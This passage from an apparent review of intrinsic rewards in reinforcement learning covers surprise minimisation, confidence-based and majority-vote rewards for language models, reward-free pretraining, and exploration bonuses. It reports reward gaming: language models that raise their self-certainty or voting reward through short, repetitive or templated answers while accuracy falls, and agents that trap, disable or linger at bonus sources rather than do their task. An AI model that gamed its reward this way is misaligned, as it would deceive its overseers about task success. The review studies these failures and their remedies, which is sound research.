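- A large three-dimensional room with a bouncing box, which the agent could freeze or trap.

IC2 and the combination of niche creation with information gain gave the most control overall. SMiRL tended to hide from the moving objects, while the information-gain agent found and watched them. In Doom, the information-gain agent turned until a monster was close, then swung its view back and forth around the monster. An agent trained with the empowerment method of Zhao and colleagues looked at the particles and the box only somewhat more often than random play did, and it didn't control them.

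The agents' behavior fit their reward formulas fairly well. With the box, IC2 usually walked up and froze it. The agent with the combined reward pinned the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing in the gap, perhaps because this small movement still produced information. In Doom, the niche-creation agent shot the monsters in front of it and then kept looking at the area it had cleared, while IC2 turned steadily in one direction and shot whatever appeared.

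These results all come from small worlds chosen because they contained movable or removable sources of uncertainty. They show that the reward can lead an agent to subdue things, but the agent might behave differently in a world full of things it can't subdue.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

Rewards for seeking surprise and for avoiding it each fail where the other works, so several groups have combined them. Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues set a surprise-seeking player against a surprise-avoiding one, a setup that Hugessen and colleagues say can make training unstable. Andrew Zhao and colleagues gave one agent two sets of skills, one for each aim. Both methods switch between the two aims on a fixed schedule.

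Hugessen and colleagues let the agent's experience decide. Before each episode, a simple algorithm chooses between the two rewards, like a gambler with two slot machines. Its feedback is how far the agent moved the entropy $H$ away from what random play produces:

$$f = \left| \frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}} \right|$$

Suppose random play produces an entropy of 100, avoiding surprise lowers it to 60, and seeking surprise raises it to 110. Avoiding surprise then scores 0.4 and seeking it scores 0.1, so the algorithm will mostly choose avoidance.

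The agent learned to seek surprise in the still maze and found the goal. It learned to avoid surprise in Tetris and in a large butterfly field, where it caught more than half of the butterflies. In a small field, it learned to seek surprise and left the butterflies alone, because random play already catches most of them there and so there was less disorder to remove. In simplified Atari games, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the game's score in Freeway and Breakout, but not in Space Invaders or Seaquest, where good play and random play produce similar entropy.

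This selection rule rewards the agent for having a larger effect, in whichever direction. That is closer to a drive for control than anything in SMiRL. It also means that what happens to the butterflies depends on how crowded the field is.

### Confidence as a reward for language models

In 2025 researchers began training language models with a related reward. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability before choosing. Training a model to reason normally requires problems with known answers. The model's confidence in its own text costs nothing to compute. One measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary and the model's prediction at each step of its answer $y$ to a question $x$:

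$$r = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that finds them equally likely earns 0 bits. If it gives one token 70% and the others 10% each, it earns 0.6 bits, and if it gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, it earns 3 bits. *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that the various confidence measures all reward concentrating probability on one token. Other methods sample several answers to a question and reward those that agree with the majority.

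The resemblance to SMiRL is only partial, because nothing disturbs a model answering a maths question the way falling blocks disturb an agent playing Tetris. The model writes the text that it has to find predictable, so it can always write something trivially predictable, which is the equivalent of staying in a dark room.

These rewards can improve accuracy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, reward an answer when the steps leading to it consistently point towards it, and add a curiosity bonus to keep the samples varied. On 500 maths problems, the model Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.4% with worked examples in its prompt and 68.2% after this training. A standard method that used the correct answers reached 67.4%, which is four fewer problems solved. Another small model, Llama3.2-3B, did slightly better with the method that used correct answers, scoring 51.8% against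 51.2%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and their limits. If a fraction $p$ of the model's answers agree with the majority, training on agreement pushes that fraction towards

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. At β = 1, a majority of 40% would grow to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, if every round went all the way. Real updates go part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the model ends up certain of its initial majority answer, provided the majority never changes. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

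Their experiments, with the model Qwen3-1.7B, fit this account. Majority voting at first matched or beat training on correct answers in three maths competitions. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Different rewards led to different failures:

- Self-certainty and majority voting degraded slowly.
- Multiplying the probabilities of all tokens favoured short answers, since every extra token lowers the product.
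- Averaging entropy over tokens favoured repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

When the team trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. Training on six problems that the model mostly got wrong still corrected two others, but direct training had corrected the same two, so they hardly represent problems in general.

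The proposed remedies mostly make the shortcuts harder to take. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that rewarding self-certainty alone made answers collapse into templates of about 100 tokens, and adds a second reward for agreement among answers. But agreement has its own dark-room problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model answering "0" to every maths problem would win every vote, and if it did so confidently, it would earn both rewards. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) update the model only on responses whose confidence compares well with that of several others, and report that accuracy lasts longer. He and colleagues place more hope in outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a proof, which don't become easier to satisfy as the model becomes more confident.

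### When the unpredictable thing is a person

SMiRL rewards predictability rather than control. Its agents controlled their surroundings only when no easier behaviour would make their observations predictable, and otherwise stood still, hid or died early. In the block world, by contrast, an agent rewarded for empowerment built staircases it had no use for. A surprise minimiser is therefore less intrusive than an empowerment maximiser in a calm world, but no safer in a disorderly one.

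An agent could make a person less surprising by leaving, by learning their habits, by steering them into a routine or by locking them in. A SMiRL agent that works from a camera image can look away. An agent rewarded for being certain about the whole hidden state cannot do this, because losing track of a person adds to its uncertainty. This reward fixes the dark-room problem, but it also removes the most harmless way to avoid surprise. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several such robots would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that an agent deployed without safeguards among living things may learn to "trap or destroy them".

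A milder version already exists in simulation. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that sets energy prices for office workers. It was rewarded mainly for cheap energy use, with a smaller reward for steady use from day to day. With a weight of 0.12 on steadiness, the controller learned in about half the time and the simulated workers' energy use became more regular. With a weight of 0.25 or more, it did worse than without the extra reward. It made consumption more regular by pushing it into the hours right before the price peak, which could strain a real power grid if many buildings did the same.

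Rhinehart and colleagues allow for an exception to their warning if the agent finds that cooperating with living things reduces its future uncertainty more than trapping them would. A person who keeps appointments, for example, is predictable without being confined. But the agent would have to tolerate some surprises to have fewer later, and it would have to try cooperating often enough to learn this. Their test worlds did not offer this choice, because the particles, boxes and Doom monsters in them could not agree to cooperate.

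## Habits that survive reward-free pretraining

Most of the agents described so far were still receiving their intrinsic reward when researchers observed them. How such an agent behaves after the reward stops is a separate question. The usual setting in which it stops is reward-free pretraining, where the agent trains on an intrinsic reward alone, then the designer removes that reward and gives the agent a task.

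### Two stages and four kinds of leftover

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, set out a standard version of the procedure:

1. The agent explores for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward. This trains a policy and a critic, which is a network that estimates the value of each action. If the agent sees camera images, it also trains an encoder that turns them into short lists of numbers.
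2. The designer copies these networks into a new agent, empties the record of past experience and switches to the task reward. The agent then has 100,000 steps to learn the task, which practitioners call fine-tuning.

In the second stage the bonus can affect the agent only through the copied networks. Four different things might survive in them. Suppose a robot spent the first stage exploring a warehouse and must now deliver parcels there:

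- Representations. The robot already recognises doors and shelves, and can predict what happens when it pushes one.
- Skills. It can open a door or climb a ramp when a delivery requires it.
- A starting bias. In its first days of deliveries it wanders into side rooms, because the new training has not yet changed its old habits.
- A goal. After long practice at deliveries, it still makes detours to see rooms it has not seen, and delivers fewer parcels as a result.

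Only the goal would be a built-in drive that had outlived its payment. Designers pretrain agents for the sake of the other three.

### Keeping the model and discarding the explorer

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, give the clearest evidence about representations, because their method, Plan2Explore, throws the exploring policy away. The agent learns a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short description and predicts how that description will change with each action. Alongside it, five small networks each predict the description of the next image. The intrinsic reward is the amount by which their predictions differ:

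$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network k, $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction and K is 5. If the networks predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the reward is 2.5. If they all predict 3, it is 0. The networks start from different random parameters, so they disagree where they have seen little data. With enough data, they would all learn to predict 0.5 for a coin toss scored as 0 or 1, so noise eventually stops producing reward. Sekar and colleagues show that the disagreement approximates expected information gain.

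The exploring policy trains on sequences that the world model generates. It can therefore head for places where the networks' predictions will probably differ, whereas the curiosity-driven game-playing agents received a bonus only for places they had already reached.

When a task arrives, the designer labels the recorded experience with the task's rewards and trains a new policy inside the world model, without taking more steps in the environment. Across 20 simulated control tasks, this policy came close to Dreamer, an agent that had received the task reward throughout. Sekar and colleagues also trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used its world model to train policies for running backward and for two kinds of flip. Dreamer's model did about as well as one trained on random actions, and Plan2Explore did better than both on all three tasks. Each experiment had only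 three training runs, but the gaps were large.

Knowledge of the world carried over here, but a drive to explore could not have done so through the policy, because the policy that did the task had never received the exploration reward.

### Skills that no one asked for

Eysenbach and colleagues kept the behaviour as well. Their method, DIAYN, takes its name from their paper, *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018). The policy receives an extra input $z$, the number of a skill, which the training code draws at random at the start of each episode. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the agent's state and guesses which skill is running. The objective has three parts:

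$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S)$$

The first is the mutual information between skills and states, which is high if each skill leads to its own places. The second rewards varied actions across all the skills together. The third subtracts whatever the skill reveals about the action within a single state, so that skills have to differ in their visible effects. Two skills that grip a cup with different force, for example, would look the same to an observer if the cup did not move. Expanding the terms leaves

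$$\mathcal{F} = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

Drawing every skill equally often fixes $H(Z)$ at its maximum. An earlier method learned how often to draw each skill instead, and soon practised only a handful. The learning algorithm that Eysenbach and colleagues use already rewards varied actions, which takes care of $H(A \mid S,Z)$. That leaves the uncertainty about which skill is running, which the discriminator $q$ turns into a reward:

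$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

With eight skills, a state earns 3 bits if the discriminator can identify the skill from it with certainty, 2 bits if the discriminator narrows it to two equally likely skills, and 0 if every skill visits the state equally often. This is the inverse-model bound on empowerment with skills in place of actions, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that it can be read as empowerment for an agent whose actions are skills.

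Without any task reward, the simulated cheetah learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk in many curves, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then picked the skill that scored best on a task and fine-tuned it. On all three robots they tried, this learned the task faster than starting from random parameters, not counting the pretraining steps.

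DIAYN's reward does not depend on whether a skill is useful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) tested DIAYN on a navigation problem and found that none of the skills reached the goal, because there were too many distinct places to go that were neither the goal nor helpful.

### The benchmark of 2021

Laskin and colleagues compared eight such methods, using the same underlying learning algorithm and ten random seeds for each. The agents controlled a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm, with four tasks for each body. A score of 100% meant matching an agent that had trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

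| Family | What earns the intrinsic reward | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Prediction errors, or disagreement between predictions | Competitive; inverse-model curiosity led on images |
| Data | States far from others the agent has visited | Competitive; led when the agent received exact positions |
| Competence | Recognisable skills, including DIAYN | Behind; no method had the best average on any task |

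The best methods reached 40% to 70%. When agents received exact positions and speeds, most pretrained agents did little better than one that started from random parameters. Pretraining helped more when agents received images, because starting from random parameters worked worse there. Laskin and colleagues take this as a sign that an important part of the benefit came from learning to interpret images.

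The benchmark's most awkward result was that longer pretraining failed to help or did harm in 9 of 18 comparisons. One possible explanation is that a policy trained on a bonus for longer has more to unlearn, but the benchmark measured only final scores and can't separate this from other causes.

These numbers are out of date. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal scores from images. It also pointed out that the environment hardly changes between pretraining and fine-tuning, which helps methods that model how the environment works. The benchmark therefore tests new tasks in a familiar environment. Pretraining still helped the paper's method when it faced visual changes and disturbances, though the environment was otherwise much the same.

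### Wide data, narrow policy

Plan2Explore needs a reward function that can label old experience. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026), Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues point out that many tasks don't have one, because the reward appears only when the agent reaches the goal. The policy's behaviour matters much more in these tasks, and they examined it near the end of pretraining.

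Pratticò and colleagues pretrained agents with five standard methods, including random network distillation, in a small grid of rooms joined by corridors. They then took one snapshot of each policy and ran it 50 times. Several of the methods had visited widely over the whole of pretraining, but the snapshots often stayed mostly in one region. They attribute this to the bonus moving between rooms. A room yields a bonus until the agent can predict it. The agent then goes elsewhere, the network forgets the room, and the room yields a bonus again.

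Much of the exploration depended on the bonus changing. An agent that loses the bonus still tends to go where the bonus last led it, but this habit is only a weak form of curiosity.

Their own method, ROVER, looks for a single fixed policy that spreads its time widely. Let $d(x)$ be the share of its time that the policy spends in state $x$, with earlier steps counting for more. ROVER minimises

$$J = \sum_x d(x)^2$$

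Splitting the time equally between four rooms gives 0.25, and staying in one gives 1. Computing $d$ for a policy requires a model of where actions lead, and that model is incomplete. ROVER assigns the part of any prediction that the model can't fill in to an imaginary sink state with an adjustable penalty. Without the sink, the policy alternated between expanding and rediscovering rooms it had lost.

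In a row of five rooms and in a maze, the final policy covered every state with about a tenth of the samples needed to explore from scratch. Both are tiny worlds with four actions, which Pratticò and colleagues present as diagnostic tests. The policy has no memory of where it has been and covers the grid only because it picks actions with the right probabilities, so its exploration is purely a starting bias.

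### Taking an explorer somewhere new

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, moved exploration policies into environments that the agents had not seen. Their own intrinsic reward, C-BET, pays for rare states and for rare changes to the surroundings:

$$r = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

$N(s')$ counts visits to the new state, and $N(c)$ counts how often the agent has caused the change $c$. Picking up a key for the third time, in a state the agent has reached twice, earns $1/(2 + 3) = 0.2$. Bumping into a wall earns almost nothing, because it counts as "no change", which soon has a count in the thousands. Parisi and colleagues reset the counts at random moments, because otherwise the reward would shrink to zero and every policy would be equally good. The drive therefore lasts throughout pretraining, unlike an information seeker's, which weakens as the agent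 learns.

In the new environment, the agent chooses its actions from the sum of two sets of scores:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(f_{\text{task}}(s,a) + f_{\text{explore}}(s,a)\big)$$

The exploration scores stay frozen, while the task scores start out random and train on the task reward alone. Suppose the exploration scores put opening a side door 3 points above walking past it. Before task training, if we ignore the random task scores, the agent opens the door about 20 times as often as it walks past. The two become equally likely only when the task scores favor walking past by 3 points.

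Parisi and colleagues pretrained agents in three grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, then tested them in ten, seven of which were new. Before any task training, the policy pretrained with C-BET handled more objects and reached goals more often than the other pretrained policies. Policies pretrained on prediction error or random network distillation acted almost at random. In all but the two easiest worlds, starting from them worked worse than learning the task from scratch with the same bonus added. Parisi and colleagues think the prediction networks learned to predict these simple worlds before the policies learned to explore, so the bonus disappeared too soon. In unseen, realistic 3D apartments, the C-BET policy visited more than twice as many places as any other, and several of the others did worse than random movement.

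An exploratory bias can therefore survive a move to a new environment, but only some bonuses produce one. In this case the bias also survived task training because the designers froze it. They expect the task scores to overtake it gradually, and suggest shrinking it over time where exploration conflicts with the task. The bias could also be fragile. No agent learned to solve the largest world, a chain of twelve rooms. The C-BET policy sometimes reached the goal there on its own, but adding the random, untrained task scores was enough to disrupt it.

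### How fast old behaviour fades

Most designers do not freeze any pretrained weights. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects old behaviour. They pretrained their agents on parts of tasks or on demonstrations, so the results apply only indirectly to agents pretrained on a bonus.

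One simulated robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall. It had already learned the last two tasks, but forgot them while it practised hammering. After 100,000 steps its success rate on the wall task was zero, though its network still favoured the right actions in some situations. By 500,000 steps it no longer did. The robot later relearned the task, but the new policy gave the old actions a lower probability than before, so it had found a different solution. Fine-tuning did little better or worse than training from scratch.

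The same happened in Montezuma's Revenge with an agent that had learned the game from the seventh room onward. While it worked on the earlier rooms, its success in the seventh fell considerably. Its success there began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again, but never returned to its old level.

These experiments suggest that habits are less safe in situations the new training never reaches, because one network handles every situation and changes made for one disturb the others. I would not rely too heavily on this finding for curiosity, though.

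Small changes can ruin the precise sequence of movements needed to pull out a peg, but a broad tendency to enter unfamiliar places might survive such changes.

Wołczyk and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the loss. The method that worked best for the robot stores situations from pretraining together with the old policy's choices, and penalises the new policy for choosing differently. With it, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time. In the dungeon game NetHack, a related method raised the score from about 5,000 to over 10,000. Such methods preserve bad habits just as well as good ones, and Wołczyk and colleagues leave open how to tell which behaviour an agent should forget.

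*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) avoids forgetting by never retraining the policy. It starts from a pretrained policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ that has a good behaviour for every reward of the form $r(s) = \phi(s) \cdot z$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state. For a new task, the agent searches only for the right $z$. The policy therefore keeps all its skills, including any unwanted ones.

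### Which leftovers the evidence supports

The evidence that learning survives pretraining is strongest for representations, since Plan2Explore's models remained useful after its exploration policy was no longer in use. Skills persist if designers freeze or rehearse them, but can otherwise fade within a few hundred thousand steps. Pretraining also biased the agents' initial behavior in Parisi's and Pratticò's experiments. The Mario agent showed a similar bias when it kept moving through a new level with its policy frozen.

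These experiments measure how quickly an agent learns a task or how much ground it covers, so they could not have shown that an agent has a goal. An agent that still valued new rooms for their own sake would look like a slow learner on the first measure and like an agent with only a well-placed habit on the second.

### Unsafe skills

A habit left over from pretraining can do damage even if it is not a goal. Laskin and colleagues warn that agents trained without a task may develop behaviour that people did not intend, and that capable robots could harm themselves or their surroundings. They call for ways to keep exploration within broad human preferences. Parisi and colleagues add that an object can be both dangerous and interesting, and that nobody would accept a self-driving car that hit pedestrians out of curiosity.

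Skill discovery is particularly vulnerable here because it rewards skills for reaching recognisable states, and harmful outcomes are often easy to recognise. Suppose DIAYN has eight skills but only four safe places that the discriminator can tell apart. If two skills share each place, each skill earns 2 bits per step. A skill that moves to a fifth place, where the robot breaks something, earns 3 bits.

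A designer could subtract a penalty for harm, using a score $\hat R(s)$ learned from people's choices between recordings of behaviour:

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z) + \beta \hat R(s)$$

In the example, the penalty has to exceed 1 bit per step to keep the skill out of the fifth place, and adding more skills raises this threshold. With sixteen skills, a skill that shares one of the four places with three others still earns 2 bits, while a skill alone in the fifth place earns 4, so the penalty has to exceed 2 bits. The alternative is to maximise diversity only among policies whose expected harm stays below a fixed limit. This removes the trade-off between harm and diversity, but somebody has to define harm in advance, and an agent that learns the limit by experience has to break things first.

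Forgetting complicates both designs. If fine-tuning can erase a robot's ability to pull out a peg, it can presumably erase its caution too, so a designer who constrains only pretraining can't be sure the robot will stay cautious during fine-tuning. Freezing the pretrained skills preserves the caution, along with any unsafe behavior the constraint failed to prevent.

### An experiment that would show a lasting drive

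To detect a goal, an experimenter would have to make exploring expensive. One design would run as follows:

1. Pretrain one group of agents on an information bonus in many randomly generated buildings. Pretrain a second group in the same buildings on an unrelated reward, such as collecting blue blocks. Give both groups memory, so that they can tell a new room from an old one.
2. Train both groups on a delivery task with no bonus until their scores stop improving.
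3. Test them in new buildings with a side room off the route. If a delivery is worth 10 and each step costs 0.1, a detour of 20 steps costs 2.
4. Vary separately whether the agent has already seen the room, whether its contents could help with the delivery, how long the detour is and which movements lead there.

An agent with a leftover habit would make the same turns whether or not the room was new. An agent that sought information only as a means would take detours to rooms that could help with the delivery. An agent with a goal of its own would take detours to new but useless rooms, even if it had to use unfamiliar movements to enter them. It would ignore those rooms once it had seen them, and stop taking the detour when it became too long. The second group is included because training on a task can produce information-seeking without any bonus.

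The experimenter could then continue the delivery training in buildings with side rooms, where every detour lowers the score. Detours should become rarer, and the experimenter could compare how quickly they decline with how quickly the agent loses an arbitrary habit of the same initial strength, such as always turning left at the entrance. The worrying result would be an agent that stopped making detours in the training buildings but started again in an unfamiliar one.

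## Bonuses added to a task reward, in games and in language models

Reward-free pretraining uses the bonus first and the task reward later. Most designers instead add a weighted bonus to the task reward, so an agent may get more total reward by collecting the bonus than by finishing the task.

### When the bonus wins

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stands next to a source, such as a noisy television, that gives a bonus of 0.5 at every step forever. Staying there is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The task gives a single reward of 10 at a goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode. If the goal is six steps away, it is worth 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31, so the agent goes to it. If it is seven steps away, it is worth 4.78, so the agent stays at the source forever.

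Looking at one step at a time gives the same result. Waiting one more step earns 0.5 but delays the goal, which reduces the goal's present value by a tenth. That loss is 0.53 at six steps and 0.48 at seven.

Halving the bonus only means that the agent starts to prefer the source when the goal is fourteen steps away instead of seven. With the original bonus, raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes the source worth 50, and the agent would then ignore the goal even if it were one step away.

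### Fading bonuses and separate explorers

The simplest remedy is to let the bonus fade. If the source's bonus shrinks by 5% at every step, the agent seven steps from the goal leaves after collecting it once, because the next bonus would be 0.475, less than the 0.478 the agent would lose by waiting. An agent twenty steps away collects the bonus 28 times before leaving.

A prediction-error bonus that comes from noise does not fade by itself, so the designer has to lower its weight on a schedule. Nobody knows the right schedule in advance. If the bonus fades before the agent has found the goal, the agent again has no reward to learn from.

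Another remedy gives the bonus to some policies but not to the one being evaluated. Never Give Up, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2020, trains one network to represent a family of policies. The network takes the bonus weight β as an input and behaves differently for each value. The policies with a high β explore, and the policy with β = 0 learns from their experience to maximize only the game's score. Because Badia and colleagues evaluate that last policy, the bonus doesn't have to fade during training, and part of it resets at the start of every episode. The agent averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where the agent trained with random network distillation had scored −3.

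Agent57, from largely the same team, made two changes. It estimates future task reward and future bonus with separate networks, similar to the two value heads in random network distillation, and it uses a bandit algorithm to pick which policy to run next based on the scores each has recently earned. It was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the usual Atari set, though it needed tens of billions of frames.

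This separation protects the score, but the exploring policies still have to act in the environment, which is harmless in Atari and might not be elsewhere. The drive also remains in the finished network. Setting β to zero selects the policy without it, and changing that one number brings back an exploring policy.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that cannot take over. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

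$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof adds up these payments along any path the agent might take. The potential of every state in the middle of the path appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the bonuses sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so the bonuses change the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged.

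Suppose the designer gives the source in the example a potential of 5 and everything else 0. Stepping up to the source gives the agent a bonus of 4.5. Staying there gives −0.5 a step, which adds up to −5, and leaving gives −5 at once. The agent has no reason to linger, but the bonus on arrival still gives it an early signal to learn from.

Ordinary bonuses don't have this form. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for arriving somewhere new but subtracts nothing when it leaves, and as Yuan notes, such rewards may change which policy is optimal. Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to cover them in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) and again in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Their potential may depend on anything, including the agent's history, as long as the episode ends, so they can convert any bonus into one that doesn't change which policy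 is optimal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that, intuitively, the agent collects its bonuses as usual and loses their total at the last step.

The penalty on the final step has to be larger than the sum of the bonuses it cancels, because discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that earns a bonus of 1 on each of three steps must lose 3.72 on the fourth. In long episodes the penalty can grow very large. At a discount factor of 0.99, a single bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode leads to a penalty of about 23,000 at the end, and a network would probably learn little from that. The conversion also needs bonuses that don't depend on the agent's later actions, and an agent that runs without episodes would never reach the step where the penalty applies.

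Under a reward of this kind, an optimal agent values information only as far as the task requires. But the theorem covers only optimal agents, and training usually stops before an agent becomes optimal. A partly trained agent could keep exploring out of habit, which is why designers add the bonuses.

### Games where a bonus hurts

New bonuses are often introduced together with better learning algorithms, so a record score may have little to do with the bonus. Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore added several bonuses to the same algorithm, Rainbow, and compared them with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action some small fraction of the time. In the first version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), ε-greedy did poorly in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents with a bonus reliably reached 2,500 points, and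 those with one of the older count-based bonuses reached 5,000 within 200 million frames. Every bonus led to higher scores than in its original paper, mostly because Rainbow was a stronger algorithm.

The 2020 version is better known because the advantage did not carry over to the rest of Atari. On other games with hard-to-find rewards, the bonuses did not do meaningfully better than ε-greedy. On games with easy rewards, the methods that had done best in Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy. However, for random network distillation, the team tested only the bonus, without the other techniques that had contributed to the method's scores.

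Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, blame the mixed objective of task reward plus bonus. In their example, every location is new at the start of training, so the agent wanders down a corridor while the task rewards lie in the other direction. They found the same conflict in real games. In James Bond, an agent trained on the score alone did much better than one that also received the random network distillation bonus, which is very useful in Montezuma's Revenge.

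Their method, EIPO, allows the bonus only as long as it costs no task reward. With $J_E$ for expected task reward and $J_{E+I}$ for task reward plus bonus, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

The maximum on the right is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the first policy against it. A multiplier α enforces the constraint, and the first policy trains on $(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{ext}} + r_{\text{int}}$. The multiplier rises when the first policy earns less task reward than the second and falls when it earns more.

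In the earlier example, a goal twenty steps away is worth only 1.22, while the source is worth 5. The agent would leave the source once the multiplier made the task reward count a little over four times as much. A designer using a fixed weight would have to know that number beforehand, and would need a different one for every game.

EIPO matched the better of the two ordinary agents in both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. However, the constraint only compares the first policy with the second, so it can look satisfied when neither has found a better strategy. Among policies that earn the same task reward, EIPO also still favors the one that collects the most bonus, even if collecting it causes damage that the task reward does not measure.

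### Training language models on checkable answers

Language models have a similar exploration problem when they train on maths questions or programming tasks. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program checks each final result, and the update makes the successful answers more likely. In the common algorithm GRPO, an answer's advantage measures how it did compared with the others in its group:

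$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of five answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its advantage is 2 and theirs is −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, like the agent in the twenty-move maze. Training also tends to make a model settle on one way of answering before it has tried many. Several teams have tried to fix this by rewarding unusual answers.

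Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, use the model's own surprise. The bonus $B$ is the average of $-\log \pi$ over the words the model wrote, so an answer made of unlikely words earns more. The total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\Big)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, ω is the weight of the bonus, α here only rescales it, and κ sets the cap. They used κ = 3, so with ω = 1 the bonus can't exceed a third of the reward.

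Suppose one answer consists of words to which the model gave a probability of 0.9, and another of words at 0.7. The first gets a bonus of 0.11 and the second gets the maximum bonus of 0.33. If both are wrong, their rewards are −0.89 and −0.67, so the confident mistake gets the larger penalty. If both are right, the more unusual answer gets the larger reward. The cap keeps the reward for a wrong answer below zero, because otherwise a model could learn to write improbable nonsense. Rewarding confidence instead also raised maths scores for a while.

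A second CDE bonus needs a value network, which estimates from the text so far how likely the answer is to be correct. Dai and colleagues gave this network up to 16 output heads, each trained on a different random part of the data, and rewarded the model for the spread between their estimates. As in Plan2Explore, the spread is largest where there has been little training data. In a simplified setting, they prove that it converges to a constant times a count-based bonus. In the experiments it shrank steadily during training, as a count-based bonus would.

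### Counting lines of reasoning

Dai and colleagues had first tried converting each answer into a short code and counting how often each code came up, but most answers got the same few codes. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced MERCI, a counting method that does not need exact matches.

Each time the model's text passes through a state, the training code draws 20 random numbers, each either +1 or −1, and a second network learns to predict them from that state. Because the draws are random, the network's best prediction for each number is its average over all visits to the state. After one visit that average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After $n$ visits the expected square is $1/n$. The squared outputs therefore give a rough estimate of how often the model has been in similar states, even if the wording was different.

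The team argues that text generation is easier to explore than a video game. When a model adds a word, the next state is always the old text plus that word, so the only uncertainty is about the reward. The bonus for a whole answer should therefore be the square root of the summed $1/n$ terms, rather than the sum of their square roots. For 100 entirely new states, the first calculation gives 10. The second gives 100, which would make long answers look far too promising.

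But noise can come from the model itself. A language model that earns money for rare text can write rare characters, pointless blocks of code or endless repetition, so it carries its own noisy television around. MERCI has three filters against this:

- It keeps only the tokens with the highest bonuses in each answer, 30% of them in the maths experiments.
- It drops isolated spikes and keeps runs of neighbouring tokens.
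- It removes content that has nothing to do with the problem, such as code in a maths task where the model can't run any.

A cap then stops the bonus from raising a right answer's advantage by more than half or cancelling more than half of a wrong answer's penalty. Without the third filter, average accuracy on the maths tests was 38.9%, below the 40.5% that plain GRPO reached with no bonus.

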